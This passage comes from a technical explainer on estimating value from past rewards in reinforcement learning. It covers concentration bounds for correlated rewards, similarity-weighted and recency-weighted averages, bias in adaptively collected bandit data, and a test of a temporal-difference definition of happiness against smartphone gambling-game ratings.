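The right-hand column is constant because an error of 10% of the horizon always corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the average. A few hundred independent rewards are therefore enough to estimate whether a learner's future reward is high or low on a scale from 0 to 1/(1−γ), however far ahead it looks. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of rewards needed from 185 to 265.

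Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, so it usually requires more data than necessary. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the average differs from 1/2 by more than 0.136 is about 0.7%, well below the 5% that the bound allows. If the rewards vary only slightly around their mean, the bound is even looser.

However, the learner has to know the range of possible rewards. If the range is w instead of 1, the error limits grow by a factor of w and the required number of rewards by w². The five rewards in the earlier example, 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0, lie between 0 and 2. The bound then allows an error of 12.1 in the estimate of 10, which covers every possible value from 0 to 20. If rewards between 0 and 1 have been seen but a loss of 100 is also possible, the required number of rewards rises from 185 to about 1.9 million.

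### Correlated rewards

When good rounds tend to follow good rounds, each new reward adds less information. A simple model keeps the previous reward with probability ρ and draws a fresh one with probability 1−ρ. The correlation between two rewards k rounds apart is then ρᵏ. Adding up the correlations in both directions gives

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1+ρ)/(1−ρ)

For a long record, the variance of the average is larger by this factor than it would be for independent rewards. The learner's t rewards are therefore worth only

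t(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, for example, 100 rounds contain about 50 fresh draws, but they are worth only 33 independent rewards. The runs have different lengths, so the average gives some draws much more weight than others.

Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, proved that the same factor works in Hoeffding's bound. Their result applies when each reward depends on the state of a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The bound becomes

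P(|m−λ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2tε²(1−ρ)/(1+ρ))

Here ρ measures how slowly the influence of the chain's current state fades. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a shorter proof by comparing any such chain with a simple one that either keeps or redraws its state at each step. That simple chain also shows that no factor larger than (1−ρ)/(1+ρ) would be valid in general.

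The next table gives the number of rewards needed for an averaging error of at most 1 with 95% confidence. The last row is for the switching machine, which repeats its previous reward 99% of the time.

| ρ | Independent rewards that 100 rewards are worth | Rewards needed at γ = 0.9 | Rewards needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 185 | about 18,400 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 554 | about 55,300 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3,505 | about 350,000 |
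| 0.98 | 1.0 | 18,260 | about 1.8 million |

A hundred rounds of the switching machine therefore give about as much information about its long-run average as a single independent reward. The machine often doesn't switch during those rounds, and their average reward is then 0 or 1 instead of 1/2.

Rewards that tend to alternate do not cause this problem, because high and low rewards soon cancel out. Fan and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward rule, the original Hoeffding bound still holds for such rewards, with no reduction in the effective sample size.

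All the figures so far assume that the first state is drawn at random from the chain's long-run distribution. If it is not, Fan and colleagues multiply the bound by the largest ratio of any state's starting probability to its long-run share of the time. The switching machine spends half its time in each state, so this ratio is 2 if the learner knows that the machine starts on a 1. The number of rewards needed then rises by about 19%.

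### A state the learner cannot leave

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 in every round it stays upright, falls over after 90 rounds and cannot get up again. Ten rounds later, it has received 90 rewards of 1 and 10 of 0. Its average reward is 0.9, so its frequency estimate at γ = 0.9 is 9, but its true value is 0.

The long-run average is also 0, since the robot will stay on the floor forever. The state gap is therefore zero, and the whole error of 9 is averaging error. Someone who wrongly treated the 100 rewards as independent would conclude from Hoeffding's bound that λ was at least 0.76.

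The version for Markov chains does not help either. The chain's long-run distribution puts all its probability on the fallen state, so the robot's starting state has a long-run share of zero, which makes the ratio in Fan and colleagues' bound infinite. The estimate also falls very slowly. The robot has to lie on the floor for another 800 rounds before its estimate drops to 1, or another 8,900 rounds at γ = 0.99.

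The estimate is too high even before the fall. If the robot has a 1% chance of falling after each upright round, its true value while upright is 1/(1 − 0.99γ), which is 9.2 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. A robot that has received only rewards of 1 would estimate 10 and 100.

There may also be more than one inescapable state. If one gives a reward of 1 forever and another gives 0 forever, the long-run average depends on which one the learner enters. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) notes that the average is the same from every starting state if the process has only one recurrent class, a group of states that it eventually enters and never leaves. With two such groups, no single λ fits every history and τ is infinite, so the limit on the state gap no longer applies.

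Wan and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their robot tasks. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, cannot stand up after a fall, so they did not use it in tasks without resets. They used Ant, a four-legged robot, but gave its legs a wider range of movement so it could recover after flipping over.

### A change of policy

A long record can also mislead a learner that has just changed its policy. If the new policy's long-run average reward is higher by k, the true value of any history rises by k/(1−γ), to within the sum of the two policies' averaging times.

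In the row of seven states, the switch from random moves to always moving right has k = 1.5, so the common term λ/(1−γ) rises by 15 at γ = 0.9 and by 150 at γ = 0.99. After 1,000 rounds of random moves, the learner needs about 14,000 rounds under the new policy to reduce its averaging error to 1 at γ = 0.9, and about 149,000 at γ = 0.99. It could avoid most of this delay by giving less weight to rewards from the old policy.

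The same difficulty arises when a learner follows one policy while estimating the value of another. In one experiment by Naik and colleagues, the learner moved right 70% of the time while estimating the value of moving left or right with equal probability. Its running estimate of the average reward settled at around 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. The estimate started at zero and passed 0.25 on its way up, so the error in the learner's centered values first fell, then rose sharply before falling again.

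At γ = 0.9, an average of 0.5 would give a frequency estimate of 5, but the correct common term for the other policy is 2.5. A centered learner can compensate for this error. If its average is 0.25 too high, the remainders it learns can all settle 2.5 too low, and the sum of the two parts is still correct. The frequency estimate has no remainder to offset the error. Updating the average with the temporal difference error brought it much closer to 0.25 and made learning smoother, but this requires the learner to keep track of states and the values it assigns them.

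## Choosing which past rewards to count

The frequency rule gives every past reward the same weight, including rewards from long ago, from different situations and from actions the learner no longer takes. A learner could instead count only the rewards most relevant to its future. But the more selective it is, the fewer rewards it averages, and the more its estimate depends on chance.

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the problem with a physician who has to forecast how a treatment will turn out for a new patient. She has records of many past patients, but they differ in age, gender, heart condition and other respects. Those who match the new patient in every respect are the best guide, but there may be very few of them. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 possible combinations, so if these are equally common, a thousand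 records contain about one exact match.

### Weighting rewards by similarity

Billot and colleagues propose that the physician use all the records but give more weight to patients who are more like the new one. The probability of an outcome is then the total weight of the cases with that outcome, divided by the total weight of all cases. If a learner gives weight sₖ to the reward of round k and applies the resulting forecast to every future round, its value estimate is

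V̂(h) = (s₁r₁ + … + sₜrₜ) / ((s₁ + … + sₜ)(1−γ))

A weighted average of past rewards is the same as the frequency estimate when all the weights are equal. If exact matches get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0, it is the average of the matches alone.

Suppose machine X gave rewards of 2, 1 and 2, machine Y gave two rewards of 0, and the learner will use only X from now on. At γ = 0.9, counting all five rewards equally gives an estimate of 10, and counting only X's rewards gives 16.7. If the learner thinks the machines are somewhat alike and gives Y's rewards half weight, the weighted average reward is 5/4 and the estimate is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5.

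The best weight depends on how much the situations differ and how many rewards come from each. Suppose a learner has 4 rewards from its present situation and 96 from others, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected reward in the other situations is 0.2 higher, but the learner doesn't know this.

| Weight of each of the 96 other rewards | Typical error in the average | Typical error in the estimate at γ = 0.9 |
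|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

Here even the plain frequency rule does better than exact matching, because four rewards are too few. The best weight is about 0.06. If the difference were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the best weight would be about 0.01, and if there were no difference it would be 1.

### The condition on merged records

Billot and colleagues justify weights of this kind by deriving them from two conditions. First, the order of the cases in a record must not affect the learner's forecast. Second, the forecast from two records combined must be a weighted average of the forecasts from each record alone, with positive weight on each.

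For example, if D gives some reward a probability of 0.2 and E gives it 0.6, the merged record must give it a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Billot and colleagues also put this in terms of decisions. A learner that would prefer action a to action b given D, and also given E, should prefer a given the merged record.

The merging condition does not specify how much weight each record gets, but the theorem shows that it constrains the weights. If the forecasts do not all lie on a single line, each case must have its own fixed positive weight, and every forecast must be the weighted average of the forecasts from single cases. The weights are unique, except that the learner can multiply them all by the same positive number. The average reduces to weighted frequencies if we also assume that a reward that has never occurred gets probability zero, and that relabelling the rewards throughout the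 record relabels the forecast in the same way.

The theorem needs at least three possible rewards. With only 0 and 1, a learner could estimate the probability that the next reward is 1 by squaring the share of 1s so far. Merging two records gives a share between the two original shares, so its square also lies between the two original squares, and the rule meets both conditions. But no fixed weights can reproduce it. The rule gives 1/4 for a record with equally many 0s and 1s, so each 0 would have to count three times as much as each 1. Those weights would give 1/7 for a record with two 0s for every 1, but the rule gives 1/9.

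With three or more rewards, a forecast is a point in a plane or a higher-dimensional space. The learner can build the same merged record from smaller ones in several ways, and each way confines the forecast to a different line segment. The forecast must lie where the segments cross, which fixes the weights.

In the weighted-frequency form, two rounds with the same reward each give the same forecast when used alone, even if their weights differ. The original paper, *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, allowed such cases but did not address them. A comment by Wang (2019) with the same title strengthens the theorem to cover them.

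The merging condition is not always reasonable. Billot and colleagues mention a learner that estimates a coin's bias and then predicts several future tosses. If record D contains only 1s and record E contains only 0s, the learner gives a probability of zero that the next two tosses will differ after seeing either record alone. If it merges D with an equally long E, it estimates that the coin is fair and gives a probability of 1/2 that they will differ. The value estimate avoids this problem because it uses only the expected reward of each separate round.

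The condition also does not suit a learner that works out from the record which cases are similar, because new data then change the weights of old cases. Yet Billot and colleagues consider the choice of weights an empirical question, since their theorem does not settle it. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) studied how well a learner can choose the weights by finding the similarity function that best fits past data. The best function is unique when there are many observations and few relevant variables. When there are many variables relative to the number of observations, finding a best function is computationally hard and there are usually several, so two learners with the same record can reasonably make different forecasts.

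### Giving recent rewards more weight

Billot and colleagues argue that a learner can give more weight to recent rewards even under the condition that order makes no difference, because it can include the time of each round in its description of the case. Shuffling the record then loses no information, and age becomes one more way a past case can differ from the present one.

A common way to weight rewards by age is to update the average with a constant step size α, a number between 0 and 1:

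new average = old average + α × (reward − old average)

The plain average follows the same formula, but its step shrinks as 1/t. A constant step α multiplies the weight of every earlier reward by 1−α in each round. The latest reward therefore has weight α, the one before it α(1−α), the one before that α(1−α)², and so on. With α = 0.1, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081.

Suppose a learner receives 0 in each of its first 100 rounds and 1 in every round after that. Twenty rounds after the change, the plain average is 20/120 ≈ 0.17. With a step of 0.1 and a starting average of 0, the constant-step average is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. At γ = 0.9, the two averages give estimates of 1.7 and 8.8 for the discounted sum of future rewards, and the true value is 10.

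| Rounds since the change | Plain average | Step of 0.01 | Step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

A step of 0.1 would also help the robot that fell over after 90 rounds. Its estimate would drop to 1 after 22 rounds on the floor, compared with 810 for the plain average.

The price is noise. For independent rewards with variance σ², the variance of the constant-step average eventually settles at

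σ²α/(2−α)

which is the variance of a plain average of (2−α)/α rewards. With a step of 0.1, the learner never has more than the equivalent of 19 rewards, however long its record is. The next table shows how the choice of step affects both the speed and the noise. The last column is for rewards that are 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Step size α | Rounds to cover 90% of a jump | Equivalent number of equally weighted rewards | Typical error in the estimate at γ = 0.9 |
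|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 19 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 199 | 0.35 |

A plain average of 1,000 such rewards would have a typical error of only 0.16. A constant step discards useful data if the rewards never change. If they do change, the right step depends on how often and by how much, which the learner may not know.

The starting average also keeps some weight, (1−α)ᵗ after t rounds. With α = 0.1, this is still 12% after 20 rounds. The learner can remove the starting average by dividing the weighted sum of the rewards by their total weight. The order of the rewards then affects the estimate even in a short record. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the rewards 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 give an estimate of 11.3, and the same rewards in reverse order give 8.7. The plain frequency estimate is 10 for both.

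A step of exactly 1−γ has a simple interpretation. The weights on past rewards are then proportional to the discount weights on future ones, and apart from the starting average, the value estimate is

rₜ + γrₜ₋₁ + γ²rₜ₋₂ + …

This is the discounted value of replaying the past in reverse. It is a good forecast if the near future will resemble the recent past, but not if rewards alternate between 0 and 1. Just after a 1, the true value at γ = 0.9 is 4.74, because the next reward is a 0. The plain estimate approaches 5, while a constant step of 0.1 gives 5.26. The constant step overestimates more because it gives the most weight to the latest reward, which is always the opposite of the next one.

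### Counting by state

A learner that knows which situation it is in might average only the rewards that immediately followed that situation in the past. This average forecasts the next reward well but can be a very bad basis for estimating value. In the three-state cycle, where the only reward is a 3 for the step from A to B, a learner that applied this average to all future rounds would estimate a value of 30 in A and 0 in B at γ = 0.9. The true values are 11.07 and 8.97, so the plain frequency estimate of 10 is far more accurate.

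To avoid wrongly assuming that it will stay in its present state, the learner can average the returns that followed each state. A return is the total reward collected from that point on, with any discounting applied. Alternatively, the learner can count how often each state led to each other state, build a model from these frequencies and use it to calculate each state's value.

A well-known textbook example shows that these two methods can disagree. A learner observes eight episodes, with no discounting. One starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after a single reward, which is 1 in six of them and 0 in one.

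Both methods value B at 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B earned 1. For A, they give different answers:

- The learner has visited A once, and the return was 0, so averaging returns gives a value of 0.
- A has always led to B with a reward of 0, so the model gives A the same value as B, which is 3/4.

The model's answer assumes that B's future does not depend on how the learner reached B, which makes all eight visits to B relevant to the value of A. Averaging returns doesn't need this assumption, but it leaves only one relevant case. The plain frequency rule is cruder. It averages all nine rewards to get 2/3 per step, so it estimates 4/3 for the two steps remaining from A.

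If each visit to B earns 1 with probability 3/4, estimating A's value from one return gives a typical error of 0.43, while estimating it from eight visits to B gives a typical error of 0.15. The average return from A fits the existing data perfectly, but the model should predict new returns better.

Suppose instead that the reward from B is 1 with probability 3/4 when an episode starts there, but only 1/4 when B follows A. If one in eight visits to B still comes through A, the model's value for A will converge to 0.69, while the average return from A will converge to the true value, 0.25. The learner could correct the model by treating "B after A" as a separate state, but it would have only one observation of that state, so the model would give the same answer as averaging returns.

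The learner can get the model's answer without storing the transition counts. It goes through the eight episodes repeatedly and moves each state's value a small step toward the reward plus the next state's value. B's value settles at 3/4, and so does A's. This method, called temporal difference learning, stores only one number per state. With 1,000 states, a table of transition counts could have a million entries.

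In the three-state cycle, a model built from one complete cycle gives the true values, because every step is certain. But the number of states can grow quickly. At the service station, a learner that records only whether each of the last twelve customers waited more than one round must distinguish 4,096 combinations. If the learner can use the fact that only the longest wait matters, two categories are nearly enough.

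### Predicting returns from the whole history

Kim and Lee's learner, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), treats the entire history as its situation, so they don't have to choose a set of states in advance. Each history is longer than the one before, so none occurs twice and the learner cannot average over exact matches. Instead, it uses a collection of hypotheses about what past histories have in common with the present one.

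Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the return that will follow, given the history, some of the earlier returns and the action the learner is considering. The learner begins with a weight for each hypothesis. When a return is complete, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that return, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two hypotheses start with equal weight and assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the observed return, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

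The learner uses the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts as its own forecast. It calculates the expected return of each action and usually takes the one with the highest. With a small probability, it picks an action at random, so that it continues to collect evidence about all of them.

To space out the returns that each predictor receives, the learner uses several predictors in rotation. Kim and Lee's theorem specifies how large the spacing must be. For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1 on their scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, the settings could be as follows:

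- The learner picks a random action in at most one round in 1,000.
- It adds up the discounted rewards over 66 rounds and rounds the result down to one of at least 1,000 levels.
- It has 104 predictors, each of which receives one return every 104 rounds.

After 10,000 rounds, each predictor has fewer than 100 returns to learn from. A learner that forecasts whole returns doesn't have to model how the environment works, but it gets much less data from the same number of rounds than one that counts every transition.

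Kim and Lee prove that with such settings, the value of the learner's policy will, with probability 1, eventually come within the tolerance of the best possible value and stay there. They first show that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The learner then nearly always takes the action with the highest true return under its own policy, so it could gain little by changing a single action. Discounting limits how much it could gain by changing a series of actions. They do not bound how long the policy takes to come within the tolerance.

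It also requires the true distribution of returns to be among the hypotheses, an assumption called a grain of truth. Without it, a learner can assign more and more probability to a false answer, like the earlier learner whose only hypotheses were payout probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The assumption is harder to satisfy for AIQI than for a passive forecaster. AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its forecasts, so one of its hypotheses must correctly describe a world that includes AIQI. Kim and Lee point to a theoretical solution that uses a reflective oracle, an abstract device that can answer questions about programs that use that same device.

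The guarantee also fails if another policy produced the data. Suppose action L earns 0.4 and ends the task, while action R leads to a second choice between rewards of 0 and 1. If an earlier policy nearly always took the 0, the recorded returns after R average close to 0. A learner that relies on these returns will choose L, although it could choose R and then take the 1. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can make this kind of error forever, even in environments where another learner could find the best policy from the same data.

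### Actions that the learner stops taking

A simpler way to use information about actions is to keep a separate average reward for each action. This works well if the learner decides in advance how often to try each one, but the averages become biased if it decides based on earlier rewards.

Suppose an action pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner repeats it only after a 1. After two rounds, there are three possible records:

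| Rewards from the action | Probability | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected recorded average is 0.375, although the action's true expected reward is 0.5. The average is too low because the learner tries the action again after a lucky first reward, which tends to bring the average back down, but doesn't try again after an unlucky one. At γ = 0.9, the learner would on average estimate the value of always taking this action at 3.75 instead of 5.

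The individual rewards are unbiased. If 1,000 learners followed this rule, they would make about 1,500 tries and receive a reward of 1 on about 750 of them, or half. The bias comes from averaging the learners' averages, which gives a learner with one bad reward as much weight as a learner with two rewards.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens under a wide range of rules for choosing actions. At any fixed time, the expected average of each action's past rewards is at or below its true expected reward if the rule meets two conditions. First, if the learner would choose an action with a given average, it must also choose that action with a higher average from the same number of tries, all else being equal. Second, when the learner does not choose an action, that action's past rewards must not affect which of the others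 it picks. The expected average equals the true expected reward only if the number of times the learner tries the action does not depend on that action's rewards.

One of their examples has two actions that pay 0 or 1. The learner tries each once, and in round three repeats the one that did better, or the first action if there is a tie. If the actions pay 1 with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the biases in their averages are

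−μ₁(1−μ₁)μ₂/2 and −μ₂(1−μ₂)(1−μ₁)/2

When both probabilities are 0.5, each average is too low by 0.0625. When they are 0.9 and 0.5, the averages are too low by 0.0225 and 0.0125, so the learner underrates the better action more.

The bias is largest when a single reward is likely to change the learner's later choices. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a learner that always picked the action with the highest average sometimes abandoned the best action after a bad start, and its bias never disappeared. They also tested lil'UCB, an algorithm that adds a margin to each average, with a larger margin for actions it has tried less. It tried the best action often enough that the bias in that action's average faded quickly, but the averages of the other actions could stay too low for a long time.

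A learner can avoid the bias by setting aside some of the rewards from each action, ignoring them when it decides what to do, and estimating from them alone. This leaves less data for both deciding and estimating. Nie and colleagues instead developed a statistical correction that reduced both the bias and the estimation error in their experiments.

### When the bias goes the other way

Nie and colleagues' theorem applies only when the action and the time are both fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier paper's title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners" because of this restriction. They show that two other common practices push the average upwards: stopping data collection when the results look good, and reporting the action that has done best.

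Suppose the learner tries the same 0-or-1 action until it gets a 1, then stops. The average reward is 1 if this takes one try, 1/2 if it takes two, 1/3 if it takes three, and so on. The expected average is ln 2, or 0.693, which gives a value estimate of 6.93 at γ = 0.9. Changing only the stopping rule, so that the learner stops at the first 0, lowers the expected average to 0.307.

Selecting which reward to report also biases the estimate. If two actions each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a learner tries each once and reports the higher reward, the report is 1 with probability 3/4. Its expected value is therefore 0.75, although each action's expected reward is 0.5. Each action's own average is unbiased here, but the learner is more likely to report an action when its reward happened to be high.

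Shin and colleagues give a formula that explains the direction of the bias for any single action, whatever rule the learner uses to choose and stop:

expected average − true expected reward = −Cov(average, number of tries) / expected number of tries

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if a high average tends to go with many tries. In the example where the learner repeats an action after a 1, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125, as before. When the learner stops at the first 1, a high average goes with few tries, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

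Opposite biases can occur in the same record. In the three-round example by Nie and colleagues, with both probabilities at 0.5, each action's average has an expected value of 0.4375, but the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.6875. At γ = 0.9, the learner underrates each action, taken separately, by 0.6 on average but overrates whichever one looks better by 1.9. The learner will probably take the better-looking action next, and that action will return less, on average, than the learner estimated.

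When a learner combines all three practices, the net bias can be upward or downward. The algorithm lil'UCB stops when it has tried one action much more often than all the others together, and reports that action. Shin and colleagues proved that its net bias is always upward, and confirmed this in 10,000 simulated runs for each of three settings. The bias was larger when the actions differed more, because the algorithm then stopped after fewer tries. They left open whether other algorithms for finding the best action have the same bias.

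### Service the station never tries

An average can at least improve with further tries, but a learner may also have no experience at all of the situation that a better policy would create. At Dong and colleagues' service station, slow service costs nothing but takes more than one round for half the customers. When the station is free, a new customer arrives with probability

0.1 + 0.9·exp(−10(W−1))

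where W is the longest service time, in rounds, among the last twelve customers. If none of them took more than one round, W is 1 and a customer is certain to arrive. If even one took two rounds or more, the probability is almost exactly 0.1.

Under slow service, all twelve finish within one round in only one of 2¹² = 4,096 cases. A station that always serves slowly therefore sees customers arrive with a probability of about 0.1 and earns about 9 cents per round. If it assumes this probability is fixed, it calculates that fast service would bring in hardly any more customers and cost 50 cents per customer, leaving about 5 cents per round. So it never switches, although fast service for everyone would earn 50 cents per round.

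A longer record does not correct this mistake, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the arrival rate under slow service. Weighting recent rounds more heavily doesn't help either, since service was slow in those rounds too. A learner that sorted its rounds by W could find a clue, because about one customer in 4,096 would by chance complete a run of twelve quick services, and the next customer would then arrive immediately. At about 11 rounds per customer, this would happen roughly once every 45,000 rounds.

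Dong and colleagues also consider a learner that does not assume a fixed arrival rate. It uses fast service in a small, random share of the rounds with a customer and checks whether its average reward rises. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows why this method fails.

| Share of fast service | Chance that the last twelve all took one round | Arrival probability | Average reward per round |
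|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% | 0.10 | 9.1 cents |
| 10% | 0.08% | 0.10 | 8.5 cents |
| 30% | 0.6% | 0.11 | 7.7 cents |
| 50% | 3.2% | 0.13 | 8.2 cents |
| 90% | 54% | 0.59 | 29.9 cents |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 50 cents |

A little fast service adds to the costs but does almost nothing for the station's reputation, because one slow job in twelve is enough to spoil it. The learner's average reward falls, so it goes back to slow service. Dong and colleagues describe a third learner that also estimates how quickly this decline levels off, then extrapolates the curve. It predicts that even fast service for everyone would earn slightly less than slow service, so it doesn't switch either.

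Their own learner distinguishes only whether a customer is present, but it adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is large for actions the learner has rarely tried and shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so the learner doesn't stop trying fast service after a few poor rounds. In 200 simulated runs, it eventually learned that its service affected later arrivals, and it earned more than a station that always serves slowly.

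## A test of the estimate on people's reported happiness

People might value their own histories by the frequency rule even where it forecasts badly. Daswani and Leike defined happiness as the temporal difference error. The data they used to test this definition did not include people's expectations, so they assumed that people follow the frequency rule.

### Expectations in the definition of happiness

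Under this definition, a learner is happy in a round if the error is positive and unhappy if it is negative. Both parts of the error, the payout and the good news, depend on what the learner had expected.

The same events can therefore make one person happy and another unhappy. If the airline passenger boarded without worries, she is unhappy overall after getting a free drink and then hearing that the engines have failed. If she had expected a crash, the announcement would hardly change her outlook, and the drink would leave her happy.

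### Rutledge's experiment and model

The data came from a smartphone game played by 18,420 unpaid volunteers. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues adapted the game from a laboratory gambling task for *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014). Each player started with 500 points and made 30 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. For example, one choice was between 30 points for sure and a spinner that gave either 72 or 0. After every two or three choices, the question "How happy are you at this moment?" appeared, and players answered by moving a slider. Each play produced 12 ratings.

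Rutledge and colleagues explain the ratings with three quantities. CR is the sure amount, if the player took it. EV is the mean of the gamble, if the player chose to gamble. RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's outcome minus that mean. Happiness after choice t is then

w₀ + w₁ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each sum runs over all choices j up to t. The forgetting factor φ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of older choices. Rutledge and colleagues write it as γ, but it has nothing to do with future rewards.

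They first fitted this model to 26 people who made 150 choices for real money in a brain scanner. The average φ was 0.61, so an event five choices back had 8% of the influence of the latest one. On average, the model explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. All three weights were positive, and surprises had more weight than expected values.

Daswani and Leike used weights from the scanner data, 0.52 for CR, 0.35 for EV and 0.8 for RPE. With these weights, taking the sure 30 points adds 15.6 to happiness, in arbitrary units. Choosing the gamble adds 12.6 before the result is known. Winning 72 then raises the total to 41.4, and getting 0 lowers it to −16.2. But if the gamble had been between 0 and a loss of 72, getting 0 would have brought the total to 16.2.

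The scanner experiment also suggests that happiness does not simply follow wealth. Participants began with £20 and ended with £28.51 on average, while their average happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change that was not statistically significant.

### How the test worked

Rutledge gave Daswani and Leike the smartphone data. Their test had six steps.

1. They ignored the rating each player gave before the first choice, which left 11 per player. They also removed 762 players whose remaining ratings never changed, which left 17,658.
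2. They assumed that a player expects the current choice to pay the sure amount or the gamble's mean, whichever is higher.
3. They valued all later choices with the frequency estimate, based on the average points per choice so far.
4. They calculated the happiness from each choice as the payout plus γ times the good news.
5. Players did not rate their happiness after every choice, so they added up the happiness from all choices so far, multiplying each by γ once for every choice made since.
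6. For each player, they picked the γ that gave the highest correlation between predicted and reported happiness.

The second and third steps treat the present and the future differently because players could see the options for the current choice on the screen but did not know which options would come next.

Suppose a player has averaged 5 points per choice over nine choices, and the tenth offers either 30 points or a gamble on 72 or 0. The player expects 36, because the gamble's mean of 36 is higher than 30. If the player gambles and wins, the reward exceeds the expectation by 72 − 36 = 36. The average reward becomes 11.7, whereas a reward of 36 would have made it 8.1. The surprise raised the average by 3.6, so at γ = 0.9 the good news about future rewards is 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36. Multiplying this by γ gives 32.4, and adding the 36 by which the reward exceeded the expectation gives a happiness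 of 68.4.

For a reward r at choice t, when the player expected e, the same calculation gives

(r − e)(1 + γ/((1−γ)t))

This is the earlier formula for the temporal difference error, with the expectation from the screen in place of the average so far. The player's average has cancelled out. The second bracket is the only part of the frequency rule that remains, and it gives early surprises more weight than later ones. At γ = 0.9, this bracket equals 10 for the first choice and 1.3 for the thirtieth.

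The calculation assumes that the player also uses the 36 points on the screen to predict the new estimate. Daswani and Leike do not specify this. If they compared the new estimate with the old one instead, the good news in the example would be 67, and the player's average would affect the prediction.

### The results

The table shows how well each model's predictions matched the ratings. "Rewards alone" predicts happiness from the points received, with older points counting less in the same way.

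| Model | Mean correlation r | Median r² | Median R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daswani and Leike | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Daswani and Leike, with loss aversion | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Rutledge and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Rewards alone | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

R² measures how close the predictions are to the ratings, while r² only measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between them. Here R² adds no information beyond r, because Daswani and Leike first standardize the predictions and ratings, which makes R² always equal to 2r − 1.

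Loss aversion means that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. With the values that Daswani and Leike took from Rutledge's work, a gain of 20 points counts as about 23 and a loss of 20 as about 35. Adding loss aversion made their model perform as well as Rutledge's. They did not report a version of the rewards-alone model with loss aversion, so the improvement may have little to do with their definition of happiness.

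Daswani and Leike point out that they derived their model in advance, whereas Rutledge's has three weights fitted to human data. That is a fair point in their favour, although those weights were fitted to data from the scanner experiment, not from the smartphone players. The rewards-alone model also has no fitted weights, and it did slightly better than Daswani and Leike's basic model.

### Why the test says little about the estimate

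Daswani and Leike call the analysis inconclusive because the expected reward was close to zero. An average choice was worth 5.5 points, while a single choice could gain or lose as many as 220. Subtracting such a small expectation barely changes a large outcome, so a model based on surprises and a model based on rewards make similar predictions.

Rutledge and colleagues separated the effects of surprises and rewards in a further laboratory experiment with 21 people. After half of the gambles, the screen showed only "outcome added to total". A model with surprises explained the happiness ratings better than one with gamble rewards instead, with a median r² of 0.43 against 0.39. A gamble with a higher mean reward made people happier when they chose it, even if they never saw the result, but less happy with any given outcome. This is good evidence that expectations affect happiness. But participants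 could read these expectations off the screen, so the experiment does not show how people forecast from past rewards.

A further problem with the smartphone test is that γ determines both how much future rewards matter and how quickly past happiness fades. Someone who plans far ahead but soon gets over a loss would need a high γ for the first and a low γ for the second. The fitted values probably reflect the fading of past happiness more than the discounting of future rewards. Their average was 0.52 in Daswani and Leike's model, close to the 0.55 in both Rutledge's model and the rewards-alone model, which use γ only for fading.

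Most players had a fitted γ very close to 0 or very close to 1. Daswani and Leike suggest that some people rated their happiness at that moment and others rated their happiness over the whole game. For players with γ near 0, the frequency estimate has almost no effect on the prediction, as the example of the tenth choice shows.

| γ | Payout | Discounted good news | Share of happiness due to good news |
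|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 36 | 0.4 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 36 | 32.4 | 47% |
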